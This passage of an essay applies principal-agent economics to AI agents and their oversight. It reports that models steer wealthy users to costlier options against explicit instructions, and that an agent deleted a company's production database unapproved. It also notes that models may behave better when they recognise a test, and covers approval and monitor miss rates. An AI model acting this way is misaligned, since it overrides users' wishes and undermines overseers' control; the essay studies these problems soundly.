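The doctor should give the AI the more informative fact if the chance that it is hostile is below a third, the less informative fact if the chance is between a third and a half, and neither if the chance is above a half. These figures assume that a friendly AI gets the most useful possible fact and a hostile AI gets the most damaging one, so real gains and losses would usually be smaller.

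The doctor gets this protection without judging any individual recommendation, but needs reliable figures for the whole population. The bakery owner could do something similar by letting a new agent choose suppliers for only one product in ten. Her protection would be weaker because one bad contract could cost the bakery more than all its other orders combined, while a mistake in the doctor's example never loses more than 1 point.

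### The same request from richer and poorer users

An AI agent that tries to be helpful can still act on its own idea of what the user wants. This is a more ordinary problem than outright hostility, which most users don't have to worry about. Phelps and Ranson's shopping agents acted this way in 2023, and a much larger set of experiments appeared in September 2026.

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay et al., 2026) tested how 13 models recommend flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science. Half of the 32 invented users were wealthy and half were struggling financially. Their jobs, health, recent life events and neighbourhoods also varied, but were balanced between the two groups. Every user made the same requests, and every model chose from the same 200 options at fixed prices. Across about 325,000 trials, the researchers varied whether the models could look up the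 user's profile or read the user's email.

They then compared the average price of the five options a model recommended to wealthy users with the average for poorer users. Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every area where they produced enough valid answers. The table shows the gap for some models when they could look up the full profile.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programmes, per year |
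|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | too few valid answers |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

The models also did this without a profile, when they had to work out the user's wealth from a full inbox, though the gap for flights was then about a third as large on average. Hiding the user's finances in the profile nearly eliminated the gap, but hiding other details could widen it. Hiding the user's job from GPT-5.5 raised its gap for insurance from $122 to $171 a month.

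These gaps do not prove that the models served anyone badly. "Find me a flight" is an incomplete contract that leaves the price open, and a rich traveller may well prefer a better seat. Priyanshu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether users would have been happier with cheaper options.

Asking for the cheapest flight closes that gap in the contract, but some models still recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users. Gemini 2.5 Flash's recommendations averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for poorer ones, a difference of $208. The differences for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only $21 and $20, so Opus mostly followed the instruction when it was explicit, even though it had the largest difference overall. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed the price against anything else.

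When users asked for a flight under $200 instead of the cheapest flight, the gap nearly disappeared for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers suggest that a model may interpret "cheapest" as the cheapest flight that someone like this user would want. "Under $200" leaves less room for interpretation, as does a limit of 8,000 boxes.

### An aim, a habit or a commercial interest

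The agent might steer wealthy users because it is pursuing an aim of its own, because it acquired the habit in training, or because its provider profits from the steering. The experiments suggest that habit is the most likely explanation.

A provider's commission is an unlikely cause, because the flights were invented, the standing instructions were neutral, and the researchers ran the three Qwen models themselves. In Wu and colleagues' test, however, models favoured sponsored products. A provider that earned money from sales might still be slow to correct model behaviour that increased sales.

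The results don't fit well with an aim of making users spend more, either. On average, the models recommended flights costing $85 more when the user was wealthy and $51 less when the user was poorer, compared with when they knew nothing about the user. An agent trying to increase spending should have recommended more expensive flights to both groups. Priyanshu and colleagues don't assume that the models have intentions.

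A habit from training would explain why models from different companies behaved so similarly. The GPT, Gemini and Qwen models even showed the most expensive options to largely the same wealthy users. They probably learned from similar text, in which rich people fly business class, and their developers then rewarded them for answers that suited the user. Training doesn't always produce this habit, since GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances in 87% of trials but hardly used them to choose flights. Researchers would have to compare the same model before and after each stage of training to identify the habit's source, as Park did with Llama.

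A user pays the same for a flight whatever caused the agent's steering, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is a habit, the developer can try to train it away. If the request was vague, the user can replace it with a number. If the provider profits from the steering, the user needs a different provider, or one that someone else inspects. If the agent has an aim of its own, it might look for another way to achieve it after the first is blocked.

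Users would also have to notice the problem. The researchers found it by having 32 invented people make the same requests and comparing the answers. A wealthy user who asks once sees five plausible flights and cannot tell from the list that the agent would have offered someone poorer a cheaper selection.

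## Whether retained rights bind when their holder cannot judge the choice

The wealthy traveller who sees five expensive flights can refuse them all, and the bakery owner can reject a supplier, lower the agent's limit or cancel the service. If power lies in the right to decide, these rights should affect the outcome even when their holders know little, but if it lies in information, the holders should mostly approve whatever the agent proposes. Economists have tested this on human principals and agents, and there is now some evidence from people who use AI agents.

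### Approving a card face down

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a card game for students in Zurich. A principal and an agent saw 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and 33 paid nothing. Whoever had the right to decide picked one card for both players. The principal started with this right and could keep it or irrevocably give it to the agent for that round.

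Both players then chose how hard to investigate. An effort of 40 gave a player a 40% chance of seeing every card, and doubling the effort quadrupled its cost. The player without the right could recommend a card but could not prove what was on it.

Principals who kept the right to choose but learned nothing about the cards followed the agent's recommendation in 94.1% of cases. Those who had seen the cards picked their own favourite every time. The right therefore had little effect on the choice unless its holder knew the cards, much as Aghion and Tirole predicted.

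These principals had good reason to approve. Agents who had learned nothing usually recommended the face-up card, so a recommendation to turn over another card almost certainly meant that the agent had found his favourite. The principal also knew what that card was worth to her, always more than 10 points. The bakery owner has no such assurance about the supplier her agent recommends, so she takes a bigger risk if she approves just as readily.

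### Keeping a right at a loss

In two versions of the game, the agent's favourite card paid the principal 35 points, nearly as much as the 40 from her own favourite. She should have given the agent the right to choose, because an agent who could not be overruled would investigate harder. But principals gave the right away only 35.5% of the time in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who gave it away earned 30.4% and 44.5% more, respectively, than those who kept it.

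Some of that difference might reflect who chose to delegate. To address this, Fehr and colleagues used each principal's own forecast of how hard the agent would work. When principals kept the right, they could have expected to earn more by giving it up in 68% of cases in one version and 92% in the other. Even with practice, in a longer game with a larger reward for delegating, principals gave the right away only 56.5% of the time in the last 25 of 50 rounds.

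Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. Some gave away the right to choose, found their favourite card and then saw the agent choose his own favourite. They were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had delegated without finding their favourite, although both groups got the same points from the agent's card. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep the right partly to avoid regretting that they gave it up.

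*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measured this attachment. Principals stated the minimum effort an agent would have to make before they would delegate a decision. At exactly that level of effort, keeping the right and delegating it should be equally attractive. The same principals later valued the possible payoffs from each option as a plain lottery, with no decision right attached. On average, they valued the lottery that matched delegation about a sixth more highly, which means they had wanted extra money to give up the right itself.

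This makes it harder to measure power by what people will pay for it. A provider could offer an approval button that customers value but almost never use to refuse anything.

The right to decide did change how hard players investigated. Those who held it investigated more than was profitable, while between 30% and 50% of those without it made no effort, even though a little effort cost almost nothing. Defenders of formal authority can fairly argue that the right to decide gives its holder a reason to learn.

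An owner should lose less by keeping the right over an AI agent than people did in Zurich, because the agent can search just as hard after being overruled. She may therefore keep a right that is worth almost nothing to her, so keeping such rights is weak evidence that people control their AI agents.

### A right to hold things up

Someone who cannot judge a choice may still be able to delay it. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) studies this power in Punjab, Pakistan, where about 600 officers buy supplies for government offices. A monitor from the Accountant General's office has to approve the paperwork before a supplier gets paid, and can ask for more documents.

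The researchers worked with the provincial government and randomly assigned the officers to four groups. One group got more autonomy through about $1,000 in cash that they could spend without prior approval and an official list of the only documents a monitor could demand for other purchases. Another group competed for bonuses of half a month's to two months' salary for getting good value. A third group got both, and the fourth got neither. To compare purchases of similar items, the researchers recorded over 21,000 purchases of 25 ordinary goods such as printing paper.

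Giving the officers autonomy lowered the prices they paid by about 9% without changing what they bought. Bonuses alone lowered prices by about 3%, which could have been due to chance. The monitors' right therefore had a strong effect, which was to raise the price the officers paid for paper.

The monitors checked documents, and the officers had adapted to this. When researchers asked officers what would damage their careers, the officers were much more likely to call incomplete paperwork a severe problem than overpaying. When the holder of a right can judge only part of the work, effort shifts towards that part, even if nobody intends it.

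Savings also depended on the monitor. Autonomy cut prices by up to 20% where monitors left a large share of their approvals until the last month of the financial year, but made no difference where monitors approved purchases promptly. Bonuses cut prices by 6% under prompt monitors and not at all under the slowest, presumably because officers under slow monitors had little control over the price. Bandiera and colleagues had not planned this comparison before the experiment began, so it deserves less confidence than the 9%.

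They explain the results with a model in which the officer and the monitor each may or may not serve the public. They chose the prices below to illustrate the model, with 100 as the lowest price a supplier would accept.

| | Good monitor | Bad monitor | No approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good officer** | 100 | 135 | 100 |
| **Bad officer** | 113 | 138 | 123 |

If half the officers and half the monitors are bad, monitoring raises the average price from 111.5 to 121.5. With the same share of bad officers, monitoring lowers the price only if fewer than about one monitor in six is bad, so monitors have to be more trustworthy than the officers they monitor.

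The bad monitors in this model are corrupt or lazy, whereas the bakery owner just doesn't know the market. She could still cause similar damage by holding every order until the agent filled in a form she understood, while the price of cardboard rose.

VoxDev's *Autonomy*, a summary of the experiment, suggests giving officials more freedom and rigorously auditing their purchases afterwards. In the experiment, auditors could still examine the officers' cash spending after the end of the year. Auditing afterwards works for printing paper because an auditor can look up the price months later and the government can recover from overpaying.

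### Withholding authority from a better AI

An organisation may have good reason to leave the final decision with someone who knows less than its AI system. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who can give authority to either a human employee or an AI. The AI's choices are closer to what the principal wants, but the employee has to make an effort to learn about the options and has less reason to do so if the AI will decide.

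Suppose the bakery employs a purchasing manager alongside its AI agent. The agent is informed about the market 85% of the time, and when it is, it picks Bell, which is worth $1,000 to the owner. The manager's favourite supplier is worth $900 to the owner. He finds that supplier 80% of the time if the decision is his, but stops looking if it isn't.

- If the AI decides, the owner gets 0.85 × $1,000, or **$850** on average.
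- If the manager decides, he chooses his favourite 80% of the time and otherwise accepts the AI's recommendation. She gets 0.8 × $900 + 0.2 × 0.85 × $1,000, or **$890**.

Although the AI knows the market more often than the manager and makes better choices, the owner gains more by letting the manager decide unless the AI knows the market more than 90% of the time. Athey and colleagues add that an owner who needs the manager's effort may invest less in making the AI reliable, or choose a biased one, because a manager with an excellent adviser is tempted to stop investigating.

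The extra $40 comes entirely from what the manager learns. If he keeps the right but starts approving every recommendation without checking it, the owner is back to $850 and still has to pay his salary. The same happens if he has lost the skill to find a good supplier. So whether a company gains by keeping a person in charge depends on how that person uses the right, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

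### Approving and interrupting

Programmers who use AI agents provide the best records of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, a programming agent that at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

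Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one continuous stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems likely, since someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. Many interruptions also drew on the user's own knowledge. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

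These figures don't show how often people failed to interrupt an agent when they needed to. They also cover mostly programmers, who know more about the agent's work than a bakery owner knows about cardboard. People were also less involved in tasks that would be harder to supervise. Among agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

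The agent often decides when the user gets a say. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 35% of its stops offered the user a choice between approaches. Such stops help users who don't know when to intervene, but the model chooses both the moment and the options. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

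By August 2026, Anthropic had stopped treating approval of each action as the normal safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That rate may not be a concern, since most actions a programming agent proposes are harmless, so the company tested whether people would refuse a harmful one.

In one study, 1,053 professional testers were hired for what they knew was coding research, but they weren't told which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The automatic check that Anthropic was introducing caught 89%.

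The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with files they would miss. They may also have assumed, correctly, that the test environment was safe. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check the default. Still, a professional should have recognised the command. Unlike the Zurich principals, who approved cards they couldn't see, most of these testers approved a command shown on their screens.

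In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) agrees that making people click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. But Willison points out that the check still misses 11% of dangerous commands, and wants more independent evidence that it can resist attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

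A person's approval can be worth less than it costs. Suppose one command in a thousand would do $5,000 of damage. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of these saves an average of 68 cents per command. Reading each request for ten seconds at $40 an hour costs 11 cents, so even this careless reviewer is worth having. The automatic check saves $4.45 per command. If the reviewer then reads the commands it lets through and still catches only 13.6% of the harmful ones, the review saves about 7 cents more per command, which is less than the cost of reading.

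A user who accepts the new default is therefore probably safer, and gets more value from the agent. She has also let a system that Anthropic designed decide which actions to stop. She can change the setting back, but the test suggests this would protect her less.

### One action or the whole system

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, which held the live records the business ran on, before the company's owner could object. The owner could have judged the plan, since anyone can see that a company shouldn't lose its database, but needed to hear about it beforehand.

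The decision that mattered was the earlier one to give the agent enough access to delete the records. Whoever controlled that access held the effective right. Once the agent was running, the owner still had a formal right to forbid a deletion, but no principal could use it.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents built on its models were irreversible, or about 8,000 in a sample of nearly a million. The figure is rough because Claude classified each action on its own, often without seeing what happened next. But it suggests that a company could require approval only for irreversible actions without overwhelming its reviewers. They would see about eight requests for every thousand actions, so they would have a better chance of reading each one.

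A company can also make more of its agent's actions reversible. If deleted records stay recoverable for a week, the owner can judge the result instead of the proposal, which takes much less knowledge. She can notice that customer records are missing without understanding why the agent deleted them. Reversibility would not help with a decision whose effects she can't recognise, such as ordering from Crane when Bell was better.

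The holder of a right over a whole system may not need to judge the system's individual decisions. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI held the effective right and used it before any customer could give the model a task. To do so, it only had to compare test results with a standard. The tests could have misled OpenAI, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, but a bad result is harder to explain away than a good one. The users who would have been the model's principals had no part in the decision.

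The US government exercised a similar right over models that were already in use. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. The models returned on July 1. The government was not a principal in Hawkins and colleagues' sense, because it had not given the models their tasks. Yet for nearly three weeks its decision overrode those of the developer and every customer, including satisfied ones. The government could exclude others from using the models, which is Hart and Moore's test of ownership, even though it did not own them.

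The withdrawal could not undo what the models had already done, and Anthropic's compliance does not show that the department had judged the models correctly. An authority can fully control whether people use a system while understanding very little of what the system does.

Such rights are also too blunt for small disputes. Even if the bakery owner discovers that her agent chose Crane over Bell, she won't cancel the service if her only alternative is going back to Ashworth, which is worth less to her than Crane. The company behind the agent can work this out, so her right to leave won't protect her from a $100 commission unless a rival offers a better agent. That right would still protect her from an agent likely to bankrupt her.

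The owner therefore has usable rights against disaster but weak ones against ordinary slack, because she can stop the whole system knowing only that she would be better off without it, but must recognise that a particular order was wrong before she can correct it.

### How to tell whether a right works

How often people use a retained right doesn't by itself show whether the right binds. Weingast and Moran argued that Congress seldom held hearings because the threat of them worked, and a 97% approval rate might likewise mean that an agent rarely proposes anything its user would refuse. Frequent use can be just as misleading, since Punjab's monitors constantly used their power to delay and the public paid more for paper.

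Comparing how often someone refuses good proposals and bad ones is more revealing. If the bakery owner rejects 10% of both, her refusals are no better than random. Anthropic's dangerous command was a test of this kind. A company could test its own staff in the same way, but, as when it tests an AI monitor, it can plant only faults it already knows about.

Timing is easier to test. The owner could tell the agent to stop on an ordinary day and measure how long it takes to stop sending messages and spending money. If it needs two minutes to stop and thirty seconds to place an order, it could place about four more orders after she tells it to stop. She should also try to run the bakery without the agent for a few days. If she can't, she still has the right to dismiss it, but doing so would disrupt the bakery too much for her to use that right.
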